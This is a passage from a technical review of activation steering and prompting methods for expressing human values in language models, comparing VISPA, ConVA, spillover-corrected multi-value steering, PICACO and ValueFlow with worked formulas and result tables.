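In the probe-calibrated variant, the strength changes with the input. The rule is to find the smallest push $\epsilon$ along $v_\ell$ that raises the probe's confidence to a target $P_0$. If $z=w^\top h+b$ is the probe's score before the sigmoid $\sigma$, a push of $\epsilon$ raises it to $z+\epsilon\|w\|$. The solution is therefore

$$\epsilon=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}-z}{\|w\|}\right).$$

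Suppose the score is −1.2, so the probe gives a probability of 0.23 that the text expresses the value. The norm of the weights is 2 and the target is 0.9. The score that corresponds to 0.9 is $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.197$, and the push is

$$\epsilon=\frac{2.197+1.2}{2}=1.70.$$

Adding $1.70\,v_\ell$ raises the score to $-1.2+1.70\times2=2.20$, which gives a probability of 0.90 as required.

Now suppose the model is already writing about the value, and another input has a score of 2.5, or a probability of 0.92. The fraction would be $(2.197-2.5)/2=-0.15$, which would weaken the value, so the rule sets the push to zero and leaves the activation unchanged.

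The main advantage of the probe rule over a fixed strength is that after steering at one layer, the next may need little or no further steering. Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so a vector added at layer 10 is still largely present at layer 11. A fixed-strength method would add another vector there, and these additions could accumulate across the 16 layers that VISPA steers.

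The target confidence $P_0$ is a setting to tune for a particular probe and model, not a real 90% chance of anything. Suppose the developer trains the same probe with a stronger penalty on large weights, and all its weights and its bias come out half as large. The probe still classifies every text the same way, but the score in the example becomes −0.6, the norm becomes 1, and the push rises from 1.70 to 2.80. For the ten Schwartz values, VISPA copies the settings of Jin and colleagues, who report them only for Llama-2-7b-chat. They range from 0.88 for conformity to 0.975 for security. VISPA's default steered model is LLaMA3-8B, so anyone who builds on VISPA should tune these settings again.

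### What Jin and colleagues found

ConVA's main test had 100 questions for each Schwartz value, such as whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of more personal ones. GPT-4o judged whether each answer prioritised the target value and whether it was fluent. On Llama-2-7b-chat, ConVA's success rate was 29.6% higher on average in relative terms, and at least 97% of its answers were fluent for every value. Three people also rated answers to 100 of the questions. Their average ratings were:

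| Method | Prioritises the value (%) | Fluent (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt that assigns the value | 38 | 100 |
| Averaging-based steering (CAA) | 49 | 86 |
| ConVA | 83 | 100 |

In its answer about holidays, the model steered with CAA did recommend tradition, but it twice wrote "holays".

These results are good evidence that the probe rule beats a fixed strength on this model. They are weaker evidence against prompting, because the prompt only defined the value and stated that the model had a high level of it. The prompt had no instruction to take a side, and Llama-2-7b-chat tends to answer such questions with pros and cons. GPT-4o wrote the training texts and the test questions and graded the answers. Its grades agreed with the human majority 94% of the time, so the grading seems sound, but the training and test material may both reflect how GPT-4o interprets each value.

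Jin and colleagues also told the model to play someone who violates the target value, and ConVA still steered it towards that value with about the same success rate. This helps against manipulation, but in a product it could also mean that users can't correct a badly chosen value by rewording their request.

Steering damages answers to questions that have nothing to do with values. On four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. ConVA therefore has a gate, a separate classifier that decides whether a question relates to the value before steering the model. With the gate, accuracy was 45.5%. VISPA has no gate, and because its selector always returns six values, even a factual question produces six steered comments. The aggregator is unsteered and may ignore bad comments, but a gate would add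 little computation.

### Replacing the value vectors with random ones

To test whether the direction of the vectors matters, Zheng and colleagues replaced them with random vectors and left the rest of VISPA unchanged. With LLaMA3-8B as the steered model and LLaMA2-7B as the aggregator, Overton coverage on VITAL fell from 35.86% to 22.34%. The table adds the scores of the unmodified models, and of VISPA with real vectors for randomly chosen values:

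| Aggregator | Unmodified model | Random vectors | Real vectors, random values | Real vectors, selected values |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.76 | 22.34 | 34.01 | 35.86 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.35 | 18.57 | 30.34 | 35.27 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.93 | 12.26 | 28.32 | 30.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.41 | 25.78 | 36.84 | 36.50 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.29 | 20.43 | 35.44 | 37.93 |
| Average | 24.55 | 19.88 | 32.99 | 35.25 |

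Real vectors clearly do something that random ones don't. However, random vectors score almost five points below no steering at all, so they may have damaged the comments. Zheng and colleagues specify only that the random vectors have the same number of dimensions as the real ones. If they drew each of the 4,096 numbers from a standard normal distribution, the vectors would be about 64 times as long as the probe's unit vector. If they used unit vectors and kept the rule that the probe must reach its target, the push would also be far too large, because a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along the probe's direction. The push of 1.70 in the example would become about 109. A fairer control would match the length of the actual push, as *Steering Awareness* (2025) does by scaling a random direction to the length of the steering vector.

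With random values, average coverage is only 2.3 points below full VISPA, so little of the coverage depends on choosing the right values. The drop with random vectors therefore mostly shows that VISPA needs vectors made from real texts. It is little evidence that the benevolence vector produces benevolence in particular. Six comments from the unsteered model would be a useful extra control, because some of the gain may come from giving the aggregator more drafts.

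### Why coverage can't choose between the variants

The probe-calibrated variant produces the least gibberish but has the lowest average coverage of the three. The first three rows below are averages over seven aggregators on VITAL, with LLaMA3-8B as the steered model. The remaining rows describe the comments.

| Measure | Projection | Averaging | Probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overton: value coverage (%) | 43.1 | 38.6 | 36.4 |
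| Steerable: accuracy (%) | 49.6 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| Distributional: JS distance (lower is better) | 0.279 | 0.277 | 0.228 |
| Gibberish (%) | 6.8 | 11.9 | 0.7 |
| Repetition (%) | 0.3 | 15.3 | 17.3 |
| Average length of a comment | 103.6 | 43.1 | 131.1 |

The gap in coverage is largest with Gemma-7B as the aggregator, where projection scores 62.23% and the probe variant 43.76%. Averaging produces the shortest comments and the most gibberish, but it still scores higher than the probe variant with all seven aggregators.

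The coverage score doesn't penalise nonsense. Projection's comments are also much less repetitive, so they may give the aggregator more distinct ideas to summarise, but that can't explain the result for averaging. Perhaps the aggregator ignores broken comments and relies more on its training, in which case part of the score doesn't measure steering.

If the gibberish rate is the share of comments that are gibberish, and comments fail independently, at least one of six comments will be gibberish 4% of the time with the probe variant, 34% with projection and 53% with averaging. A developer who chose by coverage alone would pick projection, and would pass at least one gibberish comment to the aggregator for about a third of questions. Gibberish comments matter most in steerable mode, where the answer depends on a single comment, and when only one of the six comments expresses a minority view.

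The probe variant is the better default, mainly because of its fluency and lower JS distance. Its advantage in steerable mode is less certain. On the Value Kaleidoscope items, nearly all of that advantage comes from one aggregator, LLaMA2-13B. On the OpinionQA items, three of the seven aggregators have printed accuracies for projection and averaging that are identical to two decimals, which looks like a copying error. The variants also push by different amounts, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the direction. Running all three with pushes of equal length would isolate it.

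Zheng and colleagues also report perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. A perplexity of 14 is equivalent to choosing among 14 equally likely tokens at every step. Perplexity rises by 15%, from 13.98 without steering to 16.05 with VISPA. The average increase is modest, but a few comments could still be ruined. Repetition may not raise perplexity, because a phrase that the model has just written is easy to predict. The probe variant has the highest repetition rate of the three.

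Steering produces gibberish more often for some values than for others. The rate is 11.8% for truthfulness, 10.6% for universalism and 9.7% for fairness, but zero for spirituality. These figures seem to pool the three variants, since nearly all are far above the probe variant's average. Two of the least fluent vectors are also among the most used, as truthfulness is selected for 89% of VITAL's distributional questions and fairness for 74%.

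### Weak effects and effects in the wrong direction

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested averaging-based steering on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. The vectors worked on average, but they made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. The study used a fixed steering strength and one model, Llama2-7B, so the numbers may not carry over to VISPA's probes and free-form comments. But VISPA's averages could hide the same problem, so a developer should check how often steering moves a comment the wrong way for each value.

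Braun and colleagues found two warning signs that a developer can compute before generating any text. The first is low agreement between the pairs, measured by the average cosine similarity between each difference $\Delta_{\ell,i}$ and the vector. The second is poor separation of the positive and negative texts along the vector:

$$d'=\frac{\mu^+-\mu^-}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\big((\sigma^+)^2+(\sigma^-)^2\big)}},$$

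where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's positions along it. If the means are 3 apart and both standard deviations are 1, then $d'=3$ and the groups hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 3, $d'=1$ and they overlap heavily. Low agreement and poor separation both went with weaker steering and more effects in the wrong direction.

Using too few pairs also makes a vector unreliable. Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely between samples, while those computed from 200 to 500 were almost identical. ConVA's 100 pairs fall in between. When Jin and colleagues used only 80% of their data with Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate fell by 13% to 40% for achievement and power but didn't fall for hedonism and stimulation. Computing each vector twice, from different halves of the pairs, and comparing the results would show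 which values need more data.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments by Tan and colleagues in which steering vectors generalised best when the model already showed the target behaviour without steering. If values follow the same pattern, steering will work least well for views that the model rarely expresses by itself, which are the views for which steering would be most useful in a pluralistic system.

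### Too much steering

Raising the steering strength to get a larger effect soon ruins the text. In a bachelor's thesis, *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, Diaconescu (2026) varied the strength of averaging-based steering on Llama-3.1-8B. The vector came from pairs of answers that people had preferred and rejected, and the test measured the difference in toxicity between the model's answers and the preferred ones.

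| Strength | Toxicity error |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.0215 |
| 0.3 | 0.0148 |
| 0.6 | 0.0164 |
| 1.0 | 0.0183 |
| 1.5 | 0.0189 |
| 2.0 | 0.0199 |

The error was lowest at a strength of 0.3, although only the improvement at 0.6 was statistically significant with 100 prompts. Perplexity rose from 7.7 without steering to 41 at a strength of 1.5 and 48,581 at 2.0, where the model repeated the same strings. Diaconescu attributes this to compounding errors, because the model bases each new token on earlier tokens that it also computed under steering. A short test can therefore produce normal text at a strength that would make a full-length comment incoherent.

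The toxicity error alone would not have revealed this, because at a strength of 2.0 it was still lower than without steering, although the text was useless. The usable range will differ for other values, models and layers, so a developer has to repeat the sweep, and should read some of the comments as well as measure them. Even at a good strength, steering can fail to give the answer that a user prefers. When a user wrote that assisted suicide should be illegal, the steered model hedged, but the user preferred an answer that engaged with the claim.

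### Directions that track style

A vector can pass all these checks and still represent the wrong thing. Suppose every positive text for achievement ends cheerfully and every negative one ends flatly. The pairs would be consistent with each other and the probe would separate them well, even on test texts from the same source, but the vector would partly encode cheerfulness. ConVA's data carries this risk because the prompts for the positive texts included a suggestion to end with a clear demonstration of the value and a satisfying conclusion. The prompt for the negative texts included a request for similar grammar and structure, but nothing about the ending.

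*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) demonstrates the problem on a reasoning task with the labels "entailment" and "contradiction". The model failed mostly on one label, so a vector computed from its successes and failures mainly captured a preference for the other label. A PCA-based vector had the same problem. The paper tests for this by applying the vector to a different rule, where preferring one label no longer helps. It also suggests balancing the examples by label, swapping the labels, and removing the part of the vector that points towards the output labels.

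The last of these ideas can be adapted to values. If $s$ is a unit vector computed from pairs that differ only in tone, then

$$v'=v-(v^\top s)\,s$$

has no component in that direction. For a test comparable to the change of rule, a developer could have someone else write new pairs in another format, such as dialogue or news reports, and check whether the old probe still classifies them.

Jin and colleagues looked for such contamination by translating their vectors back into words. The achievement vector corresponded to words like "perseverance" and the hedonism vector to "indulge". But the top word for security was "Installing", so some of the computing sense may have survived the pairing. The list for benevolence included both "volunteers" and ".mutex", a programming term. The method is quick and good at exposing obvious errors, but a list of plausible words doesn't show how the vector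 will change an argument.

### Do VISPA's vectors carry value content?

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test causally how the model represents values, and they call the vectors "operational approximations". But they give four arguments that the vectors reflect something about values.

The two texts in each pair are meant to differ only in stance, which is a good reason to expect the difference between them to reflect the value. The evidence from ConVA's security texts supports this. But Zheng and colleagues don't report checking whether the pairs achieve this for the 21 values that ConVA didn't cover, and a clean opposite is harder to write for Ubuntu or masculinity than for security.

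Their next argument is that coverage drops with random vectors. This drop can't establish that each vector carries its own value, because vectors for randomly chosen values score nearly as well as vectors for the right ones.

Zheng and colleagues also argue that three independent ways of estimating the direction give correlated results for the same values. However, all three use the same pairs, so they would also share any bias towards style or topic. The published results for each variant are broken down by aggregator, not by value. Gemma-7B has the highest coverage and LLaMA3-8B the lowest with every variant, but this is also true without steering.

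The results also hold for both steered models, which shows that the procedure isn't a quirk of one model. However, both models are from the LLaMA family, and both sets of vectors come from the same pairs, so a flaw in the pairs would again affect both.

VISPA's vectors probably encode some information about values, but most of the evidence for this comes from ConVA's tests on the ten Schwartz values. For the other values, the best evidence is a few comments that Zheng and colleagues print, including the toxicity comment that drifted into empty praise.

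Two papers test steering more directly. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) steers a model towards each Schwartz value and has it complete Schwartz's own questionnaires. It also compares steered and unsteered answers to dilemmas in which values conflict. *Steering Geometry* (2026) measures how steering towards one value affects the others, which would reveal whether a vector just makes the model more moralistic in general. A simple test of VISPA could give people its comments with the value names removed and ask them to pick each comment's value from the pool of 31. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The results would also show which values people confuse, and whether they can recognise Ubuntu or face as reliably as security.

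## Expressing several values in one response

After selecting six values, VISPA generates a separate comment for each, and an aggregator then merges them. It could instead steer the model towards all six in a single response. That would save time, and the response might weigh the values against each other, which people who ask for advice usually want. Zheng and colleagues decided against this because they believe combining directions in one text makes the model unstable and dilutes each value. They cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who combine several vectors, but only for concepts that don't conflict. They report no experiment on their claim in the main part of the paper.

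Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that each value's effect weakened when more than two vectors were used in a response, which gives the claim some support. The geometry of the vectors may explain why.

### Overlapping value vectors

Vectors for different values often point in partly the same direction, so a push along one also moves the activations along the others. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, measure this with a Gram matrix, which lists the overlap of every pair of vectors. If $d_1,\dots,d_K$ are the value vectors, each scaled to length 1, its entries are

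$$G_{ij}=d_i^\top d_j .$$

An entry of $G$ is 0 when two vectors are perpendicular and 1 when they are identical. A request is a list of weights $w$, one per value, and the usual method adds $\sum_k w_k d_k$ to the activations. This moves the activations along $d_j$ by $(Gw)_j$, which equals the requested $w_j$ only if the weighted overlaps between $d_j$ and the other vectors are zero or cancel out.

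Take two values with an overlap of 0.7 and a request for the first alone, $w=(1,0)$. The push moves the activations by 1 along the first vector and by 0.7 along the second. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues replace $w$ with $G^{-1}w$, because $G\,G^{-1}w=w$. Here

$$G^{-1}=\frac{1}{1-0.7^2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.7\\-0.7&1\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.96&-1.37\\-1.37&1.96\end{pmatrix},$$

so the corrected push is $1.96\,d_1-1.37\,d_2$. Along the first vector it moves the activations by $1.96-1.37\times0.7=1$, and along the second by $1.96\times0.7-1.37=0$. The corrected push is 1.4 times as long as the original one. With an overlap of 0.9 it would be 2.3 times as long, and longer pushes are more likely to damage the text.

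Dilution can change the balance when someone requests both values. Suppose they want a 70/30 balance, $w=(0.7,0.3)$. Without the correction, the activations move by 0.91 and 0.79, a balance of about 54/46. The corrected coefficients, 0.96 and −0.37, restore movements of 0.7 and 0.3. The second coefficient is negative even though the person wants some of the second value, because the push along the first already supplies too much of it.

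The correction is exact only at the layer where the developer adds the vector. Later layers transform the activations nonlinearly, so the developer can tell whether the correction works only by checking the generated text.

### From twelve climate values to four

Pan and colleagues tested the method on 1,255 questions about climate from the StackExchange forums. They started with 12 candidate values from psychology and environmental ethics, and had a language model label which of them each question involved. They then grouped values that tended to occur in the same questions:

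- Accuracy remained on its own.
- Efficiency and technological optimism became "TechEcon".
- Present-day equity, care, fair procedure and liberty became "SocialJustice".
- Equity towards future generations, precaution, ecology and resilience became "FutureEthics".

They report that the four groups capture 82.5% of the variance in the labels. But the labels record whether a question involves a value, not which side the value supports, so opposing values can end up in one group because they come up in the same debates. Liberty, which Pan and colleagues define as autonomy and freedom from regulation, often conflicts with redistributive climate policy. In their later prompting tests, they describe SocialJustice as "social equity and fairness", so someone who opposes a carbon tax on grounds of liberty can't request a value that matches their view. Tradition, the rarest of the 12 values, is in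 none of the four groups. A developer who compresses a pool this way should check that the groups don't hide minority views.

### Net steering effect

To measure spillover in the text, Pan and colleagues generated a steered and an unsteered answer to each question. A judge model, DeepSeek-Chat, then decided which answer put more emphasis on a given value. Ties counted as half a win, so 50% means no effect. The target effect is the steered answer's win rate on the requested value, and spillover is its average win rate on the other three. The net steering effect is the difference:

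$$\text{NSE}_i=\text{TargetEffect}_i-\text{Spillover}_i .$$

They compared several ways of making the vectors. Their contrast vectors average the difference between the model's activations when a prompt gives it a persona that holds the value and when the prompt is neutral. The main results, for Llama-3.2-3B and 200 questions, include the following (small discrepancies come from rounding):

| Vectors | Correction | Target effect (%) | Spillover (%) | Net effect (points) |
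|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contrast | none | 55.2 | 49.4 | 5.9 |
| Contrast | inverse matrix | 56.8 | 42.9 | 14.0 |
| PCA | none | 53.3 | 49.6 | 3.7 |
| PCA | inverse matrix | 57.5 | 49.5 | 7.8 |
| Probe | none | 55.5 | 49.7 | 5.8 |

One question was how to get a landlord to install better insulation. When Pan and colleagues steered towards accuracy without the correction, the answer relied on arguments about cost savings and property value. With the correction, the advice was to inspect the attic, take photographs as evidence and measure the insulation.

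The improvement from 5.9 to 14.0 points is statistically significant, but the effect is small. About half of the comparisons across the experiment are ties. At that rate, a target effect of 56.8% means the steered answer wins 32 comparisons in 100 and loses 18. The study collected more than 100,000 judgments, but they are spread across nine methods and several models. Each method in the main test received 9,600 judgments, all on the same 200 questions.

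Most of the gain also comes from the other values losing emphasis. The target effect rises by only 1.6 points, while spillover falls to 42.9%, meaning the steered answers emphasise the other values less than the unsteered model does. This drop counts as success under the net effect. For FutureEthics, the net effect is positive, at 2.7 points, even though the target effect is 48.8%, meaning the steered answers emphasise the requested value slightly less than the unsteered ones. Losing the other values may be fine when a user asks for only one, but it would harm an answer that should cover them all. Developers should look at the target effect and spillover as well as the net effect.

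Some of the gain may come from a stronger push. Based on the overlaps Pan and colleagues report, a corrected push towards SocialJustice alone is about 2.2 times as long as an uncorrected one, unless they rescaled it. In a test with 20 questions, increasing the strength of the uncorrected push from 26 to 45 raised the net effect from 4.4 to 11.7 points. Spillover hardly changed, so a longer push probably doesn't explain why the correction reduces spillover.

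Human comparisons of 240 pairs of answers partly confirm this. On the requested value, people picked the steered answer 33% of the time with the correction and 15% without it. On the other values, they picked it 14% of the time with the correction and 12% without it, so they did not choose the corrected answers any less often.

The correction also helped with other models and topics, but by varying amounts. On Llama-3.1-8B, which is closer to VISPA's default steered model, the net effect of contrast vectors rose only from 1.0 to 3.4 points. In a separate test on medical ethics, it rose from 2.5 to 14.2 points on average. The effect of steering towards autonomy rose from −8.6 to 4.5 points, but the effect of steering towards duties of care fell from 10.3 to 5.7.

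All these tests target one value at a time. The uncorrected method therefore adds a single vector, as VISPA does when it writes a comment with averaging or projection. The uncorrected method's low net effect shows that writing separate drafts doesn't prevent spillover. A comment meant to argue from benevolence could also give more weight to several other values, which would make the six comments resemble each other. Developers could apply the correction within each draft, using the values they want to keep apart.

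It is unclear how much VISPA would gain, because its vectors come from different data than Pan and colleagues' contrast vectors. Theirs share a large common component, which they interpret as a general shift towards opinionated text. Comparing a persona with a neutral prompt could plausibly produce that shift. VISPA's pairs compare two stances on the same value, so their vectors may overlap less. Computing the Gram matrix for the 31 values would show how much they overlap, without generating any comments.

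### Vectors that detect a value and vectors that steer towards it

The probe vectors in the table overlap with each other by at most about 0.2, whereas most pairs of contrast vectors overlap by more than 0.5. Steering with the probes could avoid the need for the correction, but Pan and colleagues found that it had a net effect of about zero on Llama-3.1-8B. The probes did detect values well, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.77. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the probe vector for a value is almost perpendicular to the contrast vector for the same value, with overlaps of 0.01 to 0.09. Pan and colleagues conclude that detecting a value and steering towards it require different directions.

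The result is less clear-cut on the smaller model, where probe vectors had a net effect of 5.8 points and uncorrected contrast vectors 5.9. The two kinds differ in how much the correction helps them: it improves contrast vectors but has almost nothing to correct in probe vectors.

The finding also doesn't transfer directly to VISPA's probes. Pan and colleagues trained their probes to detect whether a question involves a value, and a question about fairness can involve it without taking a side. VISPA trains its probes to separate texts that support a value from texts that oppose or avoid it. Jin and colleagues steered successfully with probes of that kind, so successful steering seems to depend on what the probe learns to detect. A developer should test each vector by its effect on generated text, even if the probe is accurate.

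### Asking for several values

In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues requested two or three of the climate values with equal weight. They compared steering with a plain instruction that named the values to emphasise and those not to. These are the net effects for the three pairs, with 100 questions each:

| Requested pair | Overlap | Uncorrected | Corrected | Instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
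| Accuracy and SocialJustice | 0.54 | −5.00 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Accuracy and FutureEthics | 0.55 | 0.00 | 4.50 | 6.00 |
| TechEcon and FutureEthics | 0.76 | 0.50 | −1.25 | 6.00 |

Across these pairs and two sets of three values, the average was −2.60 points without the correction, 1.85 with it and 6.17 with the instruction. The difference between steering with and without the correction is not statistically significant. The steered model hardly distinguished the requested values from the others, which supports Zheng and colleagues' claim about dilution.

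The correction did worse than simple addition when the requested values overlapped strongly. In a follow-up with 50 questions, SocialJustice and FutureEthics, which overlap by 0.87, had a net effect of 15.5 points without the correction and 3.5 with it. The correction is designed to separate similar values, which works against raising them together.

One remedy is to weaken the correction by adding a constant $\beta$ to the diagonal of $G$ before inverting it. In the earlier example with an overlap of 0.7, $\beta=0.5$ changes the coefficients for the first value alone to 0.85 and −0.40. The activations then move by 0.57 along the first vector and 0.20 along the second, so some spillover returns, but the push is much shorter. Pan and colleagues got their best result with the full correction ($\beta=0$) in a small test on Llama-3.1-8B that used 20 questions and requests for a single value.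 They haven't tested the weaker version on requests for strongly overlapping values, the case it is meant for.

The claim about instability has less support. Even corrected steering towards one climate value combines four vectors, and GPT-4o rated the resulting answers 4.00 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.98 for uncorrected steering and 4.16 for the unsteered model. Combining vectors at a moderate strength therefore doesn't have to make the text much less fluent. However, Pan and colleagues did not report fluency for requests that mix values.

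Instructions also did well with a single value. The instruction "Please emphasize" followed by the name of the value had a net effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from 14.0 for corrected steering. The effect depended heavily on the wording, with three versions of the instruction scoring 12.6, 21.5 and 29.2 points on 50 questions. Combining the simplest instruction with corrected steering at half strength produced 27.7 points on 100 questions, compared with 17.1 for the instruction alone and 12.9 for full-strength steering alone. Responses from the combination were about as fluent as those from steering alone, so developers with access to the activations can use both.

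### PICACO: searching for one instruction

Since wording has such a large effect, a developer could search for a good instruction automatically. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PICACO*, do this for several values at once. They observed that models given a list of values often follow some and neglect others. Their method looks for an instruction $e$ that maximises the total correlation between the set of values $V=\{v_1,\dots,v_K\}$ and the response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

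$$e^*=\arg\max_e\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} I_e(v_k;y\mid x)-I_e(V;y\mid x)\right].$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much the response reveals about a value. The expression is large when a single response reveals a lot about every value, instead of expressing each one separately.

Nobody can compute these quantities directly for a language model, so Jiang and colleagues approximate them. GPT-4o-mini estimates how well a response reflects each value, and the method adds up the logarithms of these estimates. This favours balanced responses. For example, a response with estimates of 0.5 for both of two values has the same average as one with 0.9 and 0.1, but its logarithms have a higher sum (−1.39 rather than −2.41). A second term penalises responses for copying wording from the examples that illustrate the values.

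The search uses 50 prompts and alternates between two steps for up to ten rounds:

1. The model answers the prompts under the current instruction, and the method keeps the ten best responses to each prompt.
2. The method generates new instructions and picks the one that makes the model most likely to write those good responses. A penalty discourages instructions that add irrelevant detail.

The result is an ordinary instruction that needs no change to the model's weights or activations.

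Jiang and colleagues tested five sets of values. A "Confucian" set contained benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, while a "liberal" set contained universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation. The largest set had eight values related to being helpful and harmless. GPT-4o rated how well responses followed each set on a scale from 1 to 5. The table has some of the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo:

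| Method | Confucian (4) | Liberal (4) | Helpful and harmless (8) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No instruction | 3.41 | 2.66 | 3.89 |
| Simple instruction | 3.31 | 2.73 | 4.08 |
| Modular Pluralism | 3.57 | 3.04 | 4.25 |
| OPRO (general instruction search) | 3.71 | 2.96 | 4.29 |
| PICACO | 3.79 | 3.14 | 4.26 |

PICACO clearly beats a simple instruction, but its lead over the best alternative is 0.1 points or less, and OPRO is slightly better on the largest set. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, a handwritten prompt with good examples beat PICACO on both the Confucian and the liberal set. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of helpful and harmless values from two to eight, scores tended to fall, though PICACO stayed more balanced across the values than Modular Pluralism did.

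Some responses scored high for naming the values in general terms without addressing the prompt. Jiang and colleagues call this fake alignment. To counter it, they multiplied the scores for the Confucian and liberal sets by a relevance rating. Anyone who judges a combined response by whether each value appears in it needs a similar check.

These experiments provide little evidence about the conflicts that matter most for pluralism. In Schwartz's theory, the values within the Confucian set are largely compatible, as are those within the liberal set. Jiang and colleagues give examples in which PICACO reconciled tradition with hedonism and self-direction with conformity, but they acknowledge that the method mainly targets values that don't conflict.

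It would also be hard to use PICACO after VISPA's selection step. There are 736,281 ways to choose six values from a pool of 31, and each set would need its own search. PICACO is better suited to a product with a fixed set of values.

### ValueFlow: setting and measuring intensity

A PICACO instruction gives all its values equal importance. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) lets the request specify how strongly the response should express each value, from −2 ("strongly rejects") to +2 ("strongly values"). Its main method is to prompt the model to answer as a person with those priorities. An alternative prompt contains sample texts written at the requested intensity.

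To check the result, they needed a reliable measure of intensity. When they asked several language models to rate the same texts from −10 to 10, the models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value 48% of the time. Ranking the texts instead reduced this to 29%. Kim and colleagues therefore built a database of up to 10,000 texts for each of 32 values, and had language models repeatedly judge which of two texts supported the value more. From these comparisons they estimated a strength $\theta$ for each text with the Plackett-Luce model, which for two texts is

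$$P(A \text{ ranks above } B)=\frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}} .$$

If A's strength is 1 higher than B's, A should win 73% of their comparisons. Kim and colleagues then converted the strengths to a scale from −10 to 10. To score a new response, a judge model ranks it against five texts from the database that span the scale, and repeats this three times with different texts. Human choices agreed with the database's ranking in 85.3% of pairs. But each value has its own scale, so a response that scores 6 for both security and benevolence doesn't necessarily express the two equally.

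Kim and colleagues tested ten models on 500 prompts. Phi-4 and Claude-4-Sonnet changed little under steering, while Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4 changed most, so a developer can't assume that a steering setting of "+2" has the same effect in every model.

Two similar values combined almost additively, so requests for (2, 1) and (1, 2) produced predictably different mixtures. When the two values were opposed, the models tended to follow one at the expense of the other. For example, when models were prompted to reject both conformity and hedonism, one score often fell sharply while the other fell slightly or rose.

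When a prompt requested five values at intensities of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the value at +2 dominated the response. Negative requests mostly weakened a value without reversing it. If universalism was at +2, conformity could fall even when the prompt asked for more of it. Values therefore dilute one another under prompting too, so switching from activation steering to prompts doesn't solve the problem of conflicting values. Kim and colleagues also tried activation steering and found it gave limited control.

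Combining values still helped predict the opinions of groups. Kim and colleagues built value profiles from 5% of the OpinionQA data and put them in prompts. Compared with prompts that only named the group, this raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% with Qwen3-32B and from 51.2% to 55.7% with Phi-4. The profiles contained information from the groups' own answers, so some improvement is unsurprising.

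### Choosing between separate drafts and one response

Separate drafts work better when values conflict and the answer has to represent all of them, as in Overton mode. For example, a single response about abstaining from vaccination that is steered towards both self-direction and benevolence may follow one value and barely mention the other. With two drafts, a developer can check that each view is properly argued before the aggregator combines them. Distributional mode also benefits from separate drafts because VISPA needs the answer probabilities under each value.

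A single response suits a steerable request from one person, who usually wants a recommendation that reflects their own priorities. It works best with two or three compatible values, or when one value should clearly dominate. It makes sense to start with an instruction, which did at least as well on average as corrected steering in Pan and colleagues' tests and also works with closed models. If the activations are available, moderate steering can strengthen the instruction's effect.

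A system can also combine the two designs by writing one draft for each group of compatible values. Security and benevolence could share a draft on vaccination that argues for protecting oneself and others, while self-direction would have its own. This would need fewer drafts than VISPA's six and keep the opposing views separate. The groups should depend on which answer each value supports to the specific question, because two values with similar vectors can support opposite answers.

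## Combining the drafts into one answer, and how VISPA scores

For a question $x$, VISPA writes a comment for each of the six selected values and passes these comments, $m_1,\dots,m_6$, to the aggregator, which has a different task in each mode.

In Overton mode, the aggregator reads the question and all six comments and summarises them in one answer. In steerable mode, VISPA picks the comment that best matches the requested attribute and gives the aggregator only that one, as a reference passage. In distributional mode, the aggregator answers the same multiple-choice question six times, each time with a different comment. If $p(o\mid x,m_i)$ is the probability it gives to option $o$ after reading comment $m_i$, the final probability is the plain average:

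$$p(o\mid x)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}p(o\mid x,m_i).$$

Only the steered model needs open weights, but in distributional mode the developer also needs to see the aggregator's answer probabilities. If the provider hides them, the developer can ask each question many times and count the answers, which costs more.

### From six comments to an answer about masks

VISPA's six comments on "Wearing a mask to protect others from a virus" all support wearing one, but for different reasons. The reason given in the security comment is that masks break chains of infection, in the benevolence comment that they protect vulnerable people, and in the achievement comment that illness disrupts school and work.

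If a user asks for an answer based on care for others, VISPA passes the benevolence comment to the aggregator, which then has a suitable argument to work from. But none of the six comments fits a request for an answer based on personal freedom, so the aggregator has to either disregard its reference passage or give an answer that doesn't follow from the requested value.

Zheng and colleagues print an Overton answer to a nearly identical situation, wearing a mask in public during a pandemic. Its four headings are utilitarian reasoning, deontological reasoning, autonomy and proportionality, and social contract reasoning. All four sections favour masks. The answer raises autonomy only as an objection, and rejects it because autonomy doesn't justify putting others at risk without their consent. The unmodified model's answer to the same situation mentions discomfort, worries about personal freedom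 and mixed official messages without dismissing them.

Zheng and colleagues praise VISPA's answer for focusing on a decision. That may help someone who wants advice, but an Overton answer should set out every reasonable view, and by that standard the unmodified model did better here. One example can't show how often this happens.

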